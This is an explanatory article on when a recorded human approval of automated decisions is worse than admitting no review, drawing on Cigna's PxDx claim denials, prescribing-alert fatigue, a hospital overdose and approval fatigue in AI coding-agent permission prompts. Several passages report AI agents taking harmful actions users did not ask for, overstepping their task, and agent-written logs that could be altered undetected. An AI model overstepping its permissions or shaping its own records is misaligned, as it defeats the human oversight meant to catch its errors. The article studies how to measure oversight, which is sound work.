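# When recording nominal human approval is worse than admitting no one reviewed

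## What are a nominal approval and a record of no review?

Organisations let software make or propose many decisions, such as whether an insurer pays a claim, a bank grants a loan, or an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) sends an email. Often a law, a contract or an internal policy requires a person to approve the output before it takes effect. The approval leaves a record, such as a log entry or a signature on a letter. People who later see this record tend to assume that someone looked at the case, but sometimes nobody did.

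Suppose an insurer's software refuses to pay for a blood test. J. Smith, a doctor on the insurer's staff, sees the refusal on a screen and clicks to approve it after two seconds, and the log records "approved by J. Smith". Now suppose the insurer removes this step, and the log records "decided automatically, not reviewed". Either way, the patient gets the same refusal for the same reason, and no person has weighed it.

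Smith's entry is a nominal approval, meaning a recorded human approval given without an examination that could have changed the outcome. The other entry is a record of no review, meaning a record that the system acted and no person examined the case. Substantive review is an examination by someone with the time, information, competence and authority to reject the output. None of these terms depends on whether the refusal was correct, so an approval that Smith simply clicks through is nominal even if the refusal was sound.

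The comparison here is between two descriptions of the same unreviewed decision, to determine which does more harm. Requiring substantive review, a natural response to complaints about nominal approvals, is a third option with its own drawbacks, and it changes how the insurer decides.

### A signature every 1.2 seconds

In the autumn of 2021 a blood test confirmed that Nick van Terheyden, a physician in Maryland, lacked vitamin D. Cigna, the insurer that managed his employer's health plan, refused to pay the $350 bill, saying the test was not "medically necessary". A Cigna medical director, a doctor employed to review claims, signed the denial letter.

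ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in March 2023, from company documents and interviews with former staff, how such letters came about. A system called PxDx compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of the tests Cigna accepted for that diagnosis. Mismatches went to medical directors, who signed the refusals in batches without opening a patient file. Over two months of 2022 they refused more than 300,000 claims at an average of 1.2 seconds each, or about 100 hours of work. Five minutes per claim would have taken 25,000 hours, or roughly seventy doctors working full time for those two months. Alan Muney, the executive whose team built the system, said manual review would have meant hiring many more directors.

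Cigna disputes the story. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed in a California lawsuit over PxDx, it says that its directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before they signed, and it calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". No court has yet decided which account is right. The two sides were still scheduling depositions when they filed their *Joint Stipulation* (2026) in August.

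But even in Cigna's version, a director who compares the codes with the coverage policy largely repeats the check that the software has just run. That might catch a software fault, but it is much less likely to catch a case where the codes leave out the reason a medical test made sense. Van Terheyden's first appeal went to another Cigna doctor, who upheld the refusal because the records showed no earlier vitamin D deficiency. An outside reviewer then read the medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. So whether an approval is nominal depends partly on which errors the reviewer could find.

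### Presence, examination and power

The word "approved" combines three claims: that a person was present, that they examined the case, and that they could have changed the result. Any one of these can be false even if the others are true.

*Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) gives the example of a clerk at a motor vehicle office who turns an applicant away because the proof of insurance is on a phone and the rules require paper. The clerk understands the case but has no authority to make an exception. Smith, by contrast, may have full authority to overturn the refusal but never uses it, because she never opens the file.

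Even a person's presence can be hard to establish. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) describes an invented case in which a firm states that a person approves every external email its agent sends. For one email to a press address, the agent's log contains a confirmation from the chat window. That entry supports only the claim that the interface logged a confirmation under a user's account. The separate server that issues permissions has no record of a permission for that email.

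A better record would be a permission stored on the server that names the recipient and the exact attachment, and that a signed-in person approved before the email went out. It would show whether someone with authority approved that particular message, but not what the approver understood, which according to Zhao even complete records cannot show. Better logging can therefore establish two of the three facts, but establishing examination requires other evidence.

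*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that a person can be a required step in every decision without overseeing anything. It adds that a supervisor who is free to step in can oversee a system without handling most of its cases. The paper uses this distinction to explain why effective oversight under the EU AI Act requires more than a person in the decision process.

None of this makes Smith a liar. She may understand her click as releasing a batch, which is what it does. She may trust the software because it has usually been right. Researchers call this automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, reports repeated warnings in the literature that case-by-case review decays into "ceremonial sign-off" when reviewers have too much to do or the output reads fluently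 enough. Her employer may also have told her that the procedure is fine. A former Cigna executive told ProPublica that the company sent the idea for PxDx to its lawyers, who said it was acceptable. The false impression arises later, when a form records "I released this" as "approved by J. Smith" and a reader takes the words at face value. Whoever designed the form is more responsible for that impression than Smith is.

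### In the loop, and apparently in the loop

Most writers on human involvement ask whether a person is "in the loop". Brennan-Marquez and colleagues also ask whether a person appears to be. They count someone as in the loop when a machine first sorts the cases and the person then has meaningful influence over the outcome of particular ones, up to overriding the machine. The two questions give four possible combinations. The table shows the names Brennan-Marquez and colleagues use for them, along with the records discussed here.

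| | A person is in the loop | No person is in the loop |
|---|---|---|
| A person appears to be in the loop | Manifest humanity (substantive review, recorded as such) | Skeuomorphic humanity (nominal approval) |
| No person appears to be in the loop | Faux automation | Full automation (record of no review) |

Examples of manifest humanity are an ordinary court hearing and a doctor using a scan to reach a diagnosis. In full automation, it is clear that no person makes the decision. People may accept this for rote, low-stakes enforcement, and may even want it in a lottery, where nobody should be judging who deserves to win.

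Faux automation hides people behind a machine. The expense-report app Expensify advertised smart scanning of receipts while paid workers typed some of them in by hand. Skeuomorphic humanity does the opposite. A skeuomorph is a once-useful feature that survives as ornament, like the shutter click on a phone camera. The human face of an automated system can also be an ornament, whether it is a chatbot with a friendly voice or a real person with no influence over the result, like the motor vehicle clerk. Wagner (2019), in *Liable, but Not in Control*, calls the second case quasi-automation.

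Smith fits her cell slightly less neatly than the clerk does. If unused authority counts as influence, she is in the loop and her approval is merely careless. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues concede that being in the loop comes in degrees, but they tie their definition to guidance from European data-protection regulators, who look at actual influence on the result. The regulators say that someone who routinely applies a machine's decisions without any such influence is "fabricating human involvement". By that test, Smith belongs with the clerk because she spends only two seconds on each case.

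The matrix also needs adjusting for records, because it describes how a system looks to the person it affects, and a record has other readers. The same refusal can belong in different cells for different readers. Cigna's managers could see the bulk process in a spreadsheet with a column headed "PxDx" that listed how many cases each director had handled, while Van Terheyden had a letter with a doctor's signature.

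### Two harms and a defence

According to Brennan-Marquez and colleagues, a mismatch between the appearance and reality of human review harms the person affected by the decision. That person expects that a good argument might persuade whoever signed it, then finds that there was never anyone to persuade. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues call this a bait-and-switch that calms people without offering them recourse and takes away a meaningful chance to contest the decision. They also note the insult of having been fooled.

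The other harm is to collective governance. The public cannot debate whether a decision should be automated if it does not know that it already is. The decision may be fine to automate, with only the label needing to change, or it may need a human reviewer, whom someone would have to pay to reinstate, usually against the interests of whoever automated it. With Smith's name on every refusal, legislators have no obvious reason to consider either possibility. The argument is conceptual, and *Strange Loops* measures neither harm, so their size in practice remains an open question.

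Brennan-Marquez and colleagues consider a human veneer acceptable in some cases. It can make an unfamiliar system easier to use, or smooth the move to full automation. Many people think a dying patient should hear the prognosis from a human being, whatever produced it. An elderly person may do better with a care robot that seems human, and in that case it might be reasonable to keep the veneer permanently.

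This defence seems to be of limited use to Smith's employer. The examples concern how someone is told a result, which Brennan-Marquez and colleagues distinguish from having a person take part in the decision. A doctor can break bad news gently while the patient's chart shows that software made the prediction. Brennan-Marquez and colleagues also point out that nobody can weigh a deception against its benefits without knowing about it. An organisation's own records are the natural place to find that out, and a nominal approval makes them unreliable for that purpose.

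### Who reads the record, and what they infer

A risk manager wants to know how many errors get through. If the log shows Smith's approval on every refusal, the manager will probably treat her as a second check on the software and assume she stopped some share of the wrong outputs. The log contains her approval rate, which is the share of all outputs she approves, but not her catch rate, which is the share of wrong outputs she stops. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) warn in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* that when reviewers approve most outputs unchanged, the cause may be a strong model or ceremonial review. A manager who reads "not reviewed" knows there was no second check and can rely only on the software's own error rate.

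When an incident investigator finds Smith's name on an approval, it suggests that she saw the case and missed the problem, so the investigator asks about her training and attention. If the case is marked "not reviewed," the investigator looks at the software and at whoever let it run alone. With AI agents, the system under suspicion may also have written the log. *Hearsay* (2026) examined harnesses, the software that runs an agent and records its steps, and found that none of sixteen deployed frameworks keeps a record from a second, outside writer. AI models set to examine such records could name a fault but could not check it, and the best of them missed half of the alterations made to the records. An approval entry in that kind of log is therefore doubtful, regardless of what the click meant.

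To a court, a sign-off is a claim about who made the decision. According to the plaintiffs in California, Cigna's policies promised that a medical director would determine medical necessity, and Cigna argued that its doctors kept this promise when they used the PxDx algorithm. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) rejected that argument. The judge held that a plan promising a medical director's decision cannot be read to let an algorithm decide while a director merely "pushes the button", and that at 1.2 seconds per request the doctors allegedly could not even oversee the algorithm. The order shows that a signature may count for little once its timing is in evidence, but it does not establish what Cigna's doctors did, because the judge had to take the plaintiffs' allegations as true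 at that stage.

A less noticed passage in the same order bears on open records, because paperwork identifying the PxDx route helped Cigna. Three of the six plaintiffs lost the PxDx part of their case because Cigna gave evidence that every PxDx refusal produces a separate letter and that no such letter existed for them.

A regulator takes an approval as a sign that the organisation followed the rule requiring one. In many American states, a company doctor must review a claim before the insurer refuses it on medical grounds. When a reporter described PxDx to the Maryland Insurance Administration, it wrote that medical directors who were "truly rubber-stamping" would find it difficult to comply with state law. The signatures alone would probably not have raised that concern.

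The affected person sees the least. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2025) defines human intervention as the work of someone with the competence and authority to change the output, and a patient who finds a doctor's signature on a letter will assume that something like this took place. Van Terheyden, a physician, read his letter as a clinical judgment by someone who knew nothing about him, and he suspected from its vague wording that the signer had taken little care. Most patients have less knowledge to judge such a letter by. Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx refusal. Former employees attributed this to the hassle of appealing over a few hundred dollars, so the figure does not show that the signature deterred anyone. Still, patients who believe that a doctor has already weighed their case will think of an appeal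 as asking for a second opinion. If they knew that nobody had looked, they could ask for a first review instead.

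## What does medical alert fatigue show about approvals?

Nobody outside Cigna can yet establish what its doctors looked at before they signed. Hospitals have better evidence about a similar click. For more than twenty years, prescribing software has warned doctors about risky orders and recorded how they responded to each warning. Researchers have checked those responses against patients' charts to see whether they made sense. Much of this research is about alert fatigue, in which doctors pay less attention to warnings because they see so many that do not matter.

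### How a prescribing alert works

*Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* (Slight, Seger and colleagues, 2013) describes the drug interaction alerts at 36 primary care practices affiliated with two Harvard teaching hospitals. When a doctor orders a drug, the software checks it against the patient's current medicines using about 5,000 interaction rules. If it finds a match, its response depends on the severity of the interaction. If the combination is life-threatening, the doctor must stop one of the drugs before continuing. If it is likely to cause serious injury, a window interrupts the doctor, who must either cancel the order or override the warning. If the risk is milder, a notice appears without interrupting the order.

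A doctor who overrides the interrupting window has to pick a reason from a list. The doctor can promise to monitor the patient or adjust the dose, state that the patient has tolerated the two drugs together before or that there is no suitable alternative, or choose "Other". The system stores the override and the reason under the doctor's name. The software only requires the doctor to pick a reason, but anyone who opens the entry later will probably assume that the doctor read the warning and had grounds for overriding it.

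### Why clinicians stop reading

According to PSNet's *Alert Fatigue* (2019), a primer funded by a US health agency, the vast majority of warnings from ordering systems are clinically inconsequential, so clinicians are usually right to ignore them. But they then ignore the critical ones too. Psychologists have found that people tend to respond to a signal about as often as responding is useful, a pattern called probability matching. A doctor who has learned that one alert in twenty is useful has little reason to read the other nineteen, but cannot tell in advance which one matters.

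PSNet describes the result as desensitisation, in which people grow used to a warning and stop noticing it. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), Ancker, Edwards and colleagues tested that explanation against cognitive overload, in which people have too much information to pick out what matters. They used the records of 112 clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York from 2010 to mid-2013. The records contained about 1.27 million reminders, such as a note that a flu vaccine was due, and 326,000 drug alerts.

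Clinicians who averaged one more reminder per visit were 30% less likely to accept any given reminder. For example, if clinicians who see three reminders per visit accept 20% of them, then under the model, those who see four would accept 14% and those who see five about 10%. Acceptance was also 10% lower for each five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The pattern was similar but weaker for drug alerts, partly because clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of them.

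Ancker and colleagues found no detectable effect of workload, but they could measure it only by counting patients and visits. They had no data on interruptions or time pressure. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* blamed both, along with alerts that arrive at the wrong moment. Ancker and colleagues also found no desensitisation. Of six newly introduced reminders, only one had a response rate that fell after an early peak. That reminder was for flu shots, which many patients had probably already had elsewhere by late in the season. The question is not settled, though, because an earlier study they cite found that responses to an alert inviting doctors to recruit patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

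Once a clinician had overridden a drug alert, that clinician overrode 99.9% of its repeats for the same patient in the same year. The repeat overrides could be a reflex, or they could follow from a considered decision that the clinician saw no need to make twice, and the log entries would be identical either way.

When trivial and serious alerts look the same, clinicians have more trouble telling them apart and treat them alike, so some hospitals grade their alerts. At the hospital studied in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, mandatory alerts intercepted 97% of the prescriptions they flagged, warnings 54%, and reminders 1% (517 interceptions from more than 52,000 reminders). Part of that gap is presumably because mandatory alerts are harder to click past.

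### What an override rate leaves out

In 2006, van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed the research on drug safety alerts and found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of them. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found a similar range, 46.2% to 96.2%. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* found that clinicians at two Saudi hospitals overrode 95% of about 4.4 million alerts.

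These figures don't measure inattention. In a study of a Denver emergency department, summarised in NEJM Journal Watch, clinicians overrode 96% of opioid alerts. The investigators found no adverse event that the clinicians had missed as a result.

Researchers separate justified overrides from harmful ones by asking pharmacists and physicians to check a sample against the patients' charts and published guidelines. In the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed, these experts approved of 29.4% to 100% of overrides. For drug interaction alerts alone, the range was 0% to 95%. Reviewers within a study agreed closely, so the spread probably comes from differences in hospitals, alerts and criteria. The kind of alert clearly matters. At one hospital covered by PSNet, clinicians were nearly always right to override warnings about duplicate drugs and allergies, but mostly wrong to override warnings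 about a patient's kidney function or age.

Inappropriate overrides are dangerous. In one intensive care study in the review, experts counted 16.5 actual or potential drug injuries per 100 inappropriate overrides, compared with 2.74 per 100 appropriate ones. An override rate combines both kinds, so it has the same defect as Smith's approval rate.

### "Will monitor as recommended"

The closest medical match to a nominal approval is the reason a doctor gives for overriding an alert, because the doctor has to enter one to get past the alert window. Slight and colleagues checked whether those reasons were true. They took the 62 doctors and other prescribers with the highest override rates at the Harvard-affiliated practices and drew eight overrides at random from each, 496 in all. An expert panel judged 338 of the overrides appropriate. A pharmacist then searched the charts to see whether the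 prescribers had done what they said they would do in their recorded reasons.

| Recorded reason | Overrides checked | What the charts showed |
|---|---|---|
| Will monitor as recommended | 121 | Prescriber ordered the test in time in 43 (35.5%) |
| Will adjust dose as recommended | 35 | Prescriber followed the dose advice, or monitored where there was none, in 21 (60%) |
| Patient has already tolerated combination | 78 | Patient had taken the newer drug long enough in 63 (80.8%) |
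| Other, with no explanation | 80 | Notes contained a possible reason in 70 (87.5%) |

The last row is surprising. Entries with no explanation usually had a plausible reason, while prescribers kept only about a third of their promises to monitor. An auditor would probably have worried about the blanks and overlooked the promises. Of the 496 overrides in the sample, 214 (43%) were both defensible and followed by the intended action.

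These prescribers were the heaviest overriders, so the average prescriber may do better. A doctor can also enter "will monitor" sincerely and then forget, so a missing blood test does not prove that the doctor ignored the alert, whereas a nominal approval implies an examination that never took place. Both records may still affect later readers in much the same way, because a colleague who sees a promise to monitor the patient has less reason to order the test.

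Poly and colleagues found that "will monitor" was among the most common reasons for overrides across hospitals. Some pharmacy software offers a reason that is even closer to a nominal approval, "Clinician reviewed", which records that a review happened but not what the reviewer looked at. Prescribers at the two Saudi hospitals gave no reason for 37.7% of overrides, which is at least not misleading.

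Records of accepted alerts can be wrong too. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reports that many physicians withdrew an order when the alert appeared and then entered the same order again later. The log had counted these withdrawals as successes, but the researchers reclassified them as overrides if the identical prescription was entered again within 48 hours.

### Thirty-nine tablets in San Francisco

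In 2013 the University of California, San Francisco medical centre gave a patient 39 antibiotic pills at once when the correct dose was one, as UCSF's *Robert Wachter Examines Highs and Lows of Digitizing Health Care* (2015) confirms. The patient was a 16-year-old boy who had come in for a colonoscopy. Robert Wachter, a physician at the hospital, reconstructed the error in his book *The Digital Doctor*. The order passed through four handlers, including a robot.

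A doctor entered the order first, using an ordering program that the hospital's own investigation later found overly complex. According to PSNet, colleagues had advised this doctor to "just ignore the alerts". The doctor submitted the order with the wrong dose and a valid electronic signature.

The order then went to Benjamin Chan, the paediatric pharmacist, for formal approval. O'Reilly's *The Pharmacist*, a preview of a chapter from Wachter's book, explains that the hospital let no order go straight from a doctor to a nurse, and that Chan had to sign off on every one for the children's wards. *The downsides of automating health care*, by a surgeon who blogs as Skeptical Scalpel (2015), summarises the hospital's investigation, which found that the satellite pharmacy was too busy and prone to distractions. Chan approved the order, so two professionals had now signed off on it.

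The order then went to the robot, a $7 million machine, which packed the 38½ tablets into bar-coded wrappers as ordered. Technicians sorted the packages by destination and did not check the contents. On his blog Rough Type, Nicholas Carr, a critic of automation, quotes Chan's explanation that the hospital had "eliminated the step of the pharmacist checking on the robot" because the machine was so expensive and so accurate.

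The last person was Brooke Levitt, a nurse with ten months at the hospital who was covering an unfamiliar floor. GBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016) reports that the dose seemed large to her, and that she thought of asking the head nurse but decided against it because the head nurse was busy. She scanned the barcode on the first pill, and the scanner confirmed a dose of 39. She wondered whether the boy was in a research programme, then gave him the pills. Hours later he had a seizure and stopped breathing, but he survived.

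Each of these steps seemed to confirm that the order was correct, but the confirmations were not independent. The robot packed what the order specified, and the scanner compared the package with that same order, so neither could detect a wrong dose that the doctor had entered and the pharmacist had approved. By the time Levitt held the scanner, she had what looked like several confirmations, nearly all based on one mistaken entry.

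Levitt looked at the pills and correctly suspected a problem, so her step was not a nominal approval. She was misled by how reliable the earlier steps appeared. Carr argues that the sealed, bar-coded package practically guaranteed that she would reject her own doubts. Wachter told GBH that people defer to the technology because they have become used to it being right more often than they are. The investigation also blamed a hospital culture that may have discouraged staff from questioning authority or the computer.

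An honest label, such as "packed by robot, contents not checked", might have led her to phone, but she would still have known that a pharmacist had to approve the order, and the head nurse would still have been busy. The case is also extreme, and Wachter holds that patients are far safer with computers than without them. But the pattern recurs in another case on PSNet, in which a resident overrode an alert about a high dose of phenytoin, an epilepsy drug. The hospital pharmacy probably missed or overrode an alert too, and a community pharmacy then filled the prescription without questioning it.

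### Why ignored alerts stay on the screen

Hospitals know all this, but most of the alerts remain. PSNet cites a 2016 commentary which found that software developers were reluctant to remove alerts because they feared being held liable if a patient was harmed without a warning. When a doctor overrides an alert, the log shows that the doctor made the decision, whereas a vendor that deletes the alert has itself decided not to warn. The vendor also loses very little by keeping a useless alert, because clinicians are the ones who have to attend to it.

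A more defensible reason to keep an alert that people usually override is that it sometimes works. In the Denver emergency department, 38 of 4,692 responses to opioid alerts, or about one in 123, may have prevented an adverse event. Whether that justifies the other 122 interruptions depends on how they affect the clinicians' attention, which a count of prevented events doesn't measure.

Removing alerts is also tedious. Children's Hospital Association's *How One Hospital Reduced EMR Alerts by 52%* (2026) describes a team that met every week and read the comments staff had typed into the alerts. For each change, the team filed a request with the IT department and met with the people affected. One member recalled "so many alerts telling clinicians what they already knew".

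Studies report that staff respond better to alerts after such clean-ups. Ancker and colleagues cite a children's hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after it retired irrelevant alerts. The People's Pharmacy reports that overrides also dropped at St. Jude Children's Research Hospital after a team removed unnecessary alerts and added information to the most important ones. Both are before-and-after comparisons, not randomised trials.

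A falling override rate is also weaker evidence of improved attention than it seems. Suppose pharmacists see 1,000 alerts and accept 70, an override rate of 93%. The hospital then deletes 500 of the alerts they overrode. If the pharmacists behave exactly as before, they accept 70 of the remaining 500, and the override rate falls to 86%. The children's hospital may well have improved its pharmacists' attention, but its override rate could have fallen without any improvement. A better test would compare how many of the important warnings pharmacists heeded before and after the change.

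Some evidence suggests that people respond when an alert tells them something new. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers alerts for patients whose genes affect how they process certain painkillers. Clinicians accepted 1,479 of 2,361 alerts, or 63%. They accepted 40% when the patient had already taken such a drug and about 96% in the remaining cases. Cutting false alarms has limits, however. The Harvard-affiliated practices had already done so, and clinicians there accepted 40% of interaction alerts, yet the experts still judged nearly a third of the sampled overrides inappropriate.

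### An alert interrupts, an approval ratifies

A prescribing alert appears after a doctor has chosen a drug, usually after seeing the patient. At the insurer, the software decides first and Smith is supposed to object if the decision is wrong. A doctor who dismisses an alert unread may still be relying on an examination of the patient, but when Smith approves a refusal unread, no person has judged the case. Experts found many alert overrides justified, but that isn't evidence that unread approvals are sound, because those will be right only as often as the software is.

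Alert fatigue also leads clinicians to disregard the software, whereas automation bias leads reviewers to defer to it. The San Francisco overdose involved both errors. A doctor's colleagues had recommended ignoring the computer, and a nurse trusted it over what she saw herself.

The effect of high volume and low yield probably does carry over. A reviewer whose software is right 99 times in 100 has very little to find, much like a doctor whose alerts rarely matter, and both can clear the screen with one click. This is an extrapolation from prescribing, and approval prompts in AI coding tools or the boxes on a surgical checklist are closer in form to what Smith does. Hospital researchers could also check whether doctors followed through, which few auditors of approvals can do. A doctor who promises to monitor a patient should leave a dated blood test in the chart, where researchers can look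 for it. Smith promises nothing further when she approves a file, and her log entry would be the same if she had read it carefully.

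## How can anyone tell whether an approval involved review?

An auditor can't tell from Smith's log entry alone whether she read a file. Most organisations already have the approval rate, but it is less useful than it seems.

### What a 97% approval rate can hide

Suppose Smith approves 97% of the software's refusals and never rejects a correct one. The 3% she rejects are then all errors, and that figure equals the share of refusals that are wrong multiplied by the share of those errors she catches. Many combinations give 3%. For example, 3% of the refusals could be wrong and she catches every error, or 30% could be wrong and she catches one error in ten.

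| Refusals that are wrong | Smith's catch rate | Approval rate | Undetected errors, as a share of all refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 100% | 97% | 0% |
| 10% | 30% | 97% | 7% |
| 30% | 10% | 97% | 27% |

Suppose Smith overturns 3% of the refusals she handles. If 3% of the refusals are wrong, she is a perfect reviewer. If 30% are wrong, she misses nine errors in ten, and 27% of the refusals she handles are wrong but still stand.

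Real reviewers also reject some correct outputs, which makes the approval rate even less informative. If Smith rejected three refusals in every hundred at random, without opening a file, she would still approve 97%, but her catch rate would be 3%.

To tell these cases apart, an auditor has to measure either the error rate or the catch rate separately. The most direct way to measure the catch rate is to seed known errors among real cases.

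### How often people stop a seeded error

Claude Code is an AI agent that writes and runs software on a developer's computer. In its manual mode, it shows a permission prompt before it runs a command, and the developer approves or rejects it. In August 2026 its maker, Anthropic, announced that an automated check would replace most of these prompts by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) cites users' 97% approval rate for the prompts as one reason for the change.

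To measure how often people approve dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were in an evaluation, but not what behaviour it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text on the screen changed, so nothing dangerous could run. The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the automated check stopped 937 (89%).

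The testers added little as a second check because they caught few of the commands that the software missed. Of the 116 commands it missed, they stopped six, or about 5%, compared with about 15% of the commands that the software also stopped. Using both checks would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% with the software alone to 89.6%.

Testers stopped the dangerous command about 17% of the time when it appeared early in a session and about 5% of the time after 50 or more prompts, while the software's rate stayed flat. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes this as approval fatigue, which is much like alert fatigue in hospitals. The drop may overstate the effect of fatigue, though, because each tester saw only one dangerous command. The two rates therefore come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster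 from the start.

Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval, but only 3% of permission prompts. A plan describes what the user is about to get, and plans arrive less often than requests to run a command. The 39% isn't a catch rate either, because users can reject a sound plan when they want something else. Much of the 3% probably consists of safe commands rejected for the same reason. If users caught dangerous commands at the testers' rate and rejected nothing else, about 22% of all commands would have to be dangerous to produce a 3% rejection rate, and Anthropic thinks most commands are safe and routine.

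The study has limits. The testers worked in an environment built for the purpose, with no code of their own to lose, which may have made them careless, although knowing that someone was watching may have made them more careful. Anthropic was also evaluating its own product. It reports a similar advantage for the automated check in real use, where 6.3% of manually approved sessions contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of sessions under the automated check. But those figures cover only sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and users had chosen their own mode.

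In an earlier test, the automated check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Some of those actions were in the test set because an employee had refused to approve them, so people do sometimes catch this kind of error. The company wrote that switching to the automated check is "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. It advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

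*A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomised trial, published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026, in which 48 physicians classified heart sounds with the help of an AI. The researchers lowered the AI's reliability from 90% to 60%, then 50%, and finally 0%. In the last block they also deliberately mismatched the sounds and the visual cues. Even with their professional training, the physicians fell from about 81% accuracy to about 58%.

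Neely rightly concludes that the physicians did not reliably override the machine, but they did disagree with it more than half the time. When the AI was always wrong, they could only answer correctly by disagreeing with it, and 58% of their answers were correct. Most did not recognise that the system had deteriorated. Only 12.5% of them (six people) said so unprompted, and 37.5% said so when asked directly. An organisation that relies on its reviewers to report a failing system could wait a long time, even if they are correcting many of its errors.

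The trial tested one diagnostic skill in a laboratory task. More than a third of the participants were still in training, and the AI failed far more abruptly than most systems do in practice. The researchers call their results initial evidence.

### Twice the code and no more reversions

At one software company, more unreviewed work did not lead to more visible failures, though it should have if reviewers catch so little. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, or proposed code changes, at the company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, and he measured output in pull requests.

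The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. Total pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The typical reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, but the number of approvals they gave without a comment roughly doubled.

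Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, found that the amount of code in leading open-source AI projects rose while human review comments per line fell.

A silent approval can come from a reviewer who read a good change carefully and had nothing to add, but it leaves the same record as a reflexive click. A rise in silent approvals under a doubled workload looks suspicious, yet the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-written change, developers were also no more likely to follow it with a bug fix than with a new feature.

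Thin review does not necessarily mean worse results. Reversions stayed flat, perhaps because the AI's code was good. Automated reviewers may also have caught its errors, since their coverage rose from about 19% of pull requests to 84%. He and colleagues treat the flat reversions as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but not as proof that there was no harm.

Reversions miss many problems because someone has to notice a fault, trace it to a particular change, and decide that undoing the change is easier than patching it. An undiscovered security hole doesn't lead to a reversion, and neither does code that works today but will be hard to maintain. Reversions can also rise while their share of pull requests falls. Reversions per developer rose about 1.4 times, but total pull requests rose faster.

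Smith's employer would have an even weaker signal, because its closest equivalent to a reversion is a successful appeal, and Cigna expected few patients to appeal.

### Rules that take the catch rate for granted

Laws that mandate human approval seldom require any of this evidence. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, fourteen stress that officials must keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human input. Green compared the tasks these policies assign to people with research on how people use algorithms, and concluded that the vast majority of the evidence suggests people cannot reliably perform any of those tasks.

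Green most strongly criticises the rules about "solely" automated decisions. Read literally, they exempt a decision if a person has any part in it, so an organisation can avoid the restrictions by having someone click to approve. He argues that oversight requirements in general provide a "false sense of security", because officials adopt flawed algorithms while relying on a safeguard that doesn't work.

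The evidence is mixed. Green cites an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. Human review evidently helps in some settings, but agencies can't tell which ones without testing. Green would require agencies to show that their proposed form of oversight works before they adopt an algorithm.

### Testing a reviewer with seeded errors

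Suppose the insurer places 20 wrong refusals in Smith's queue over a few weeks, and she catches all 20. She may still miss some errors. If her true catch rate is *c*, her chance of catching 20 in a row is *c*²⁰. That chance is about 12% for a catch rate of 90%, and it drops to 5% at a catch rate of about 86%. This is the 95% lower bound, so the insurer can reasonably claim that Smith catches at least 86% of errors like these.

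Stronger claims need many more seeded errors. Smith would have to catch 59 in a row to put the lower bound at 95%, and 299 in a row to put it at 99%. If she caught 18 of the 20, the bound would fall to about 72%.

The calculation assumes that Smith is equally likely to catch each error, which approval fatigue makes doubtful. Her catch rate on twenty errors seeded on quiet mornings is a poor guide to her catch rate late on a busy afternoon. Anthropic's study measured the average of a large group quite precisely, but it seeded only one command per person, so it could not show whether any particular tester was a good reviewer.

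The errors also have to resemble the ones the software makes. If the insurer plants mistyped diagnosis codes in refusals, Smith can catch them all without opening a file. She would still miss a case like Van Terheyden's, in which the codes were correct and the reason for the test was in the medical record.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) offers a way to measure this gap. The paper is about software security, where AI models increasingly write and check code, but the method also works for human checkers. The auditor divides the checker's miss rate on the system's own errors by the checker's miss rate on independently seeded errors. A ratio of 1 means the checker's failures are independent of the system's. If Smith misses 10% of the seeded errors but 40% of the software's own, the ratio is 4, and the seeded test has made her look much better at catching the software's errors than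 she is. Calculating the ratio takes work because someone first has to find a set of the software's real errors.

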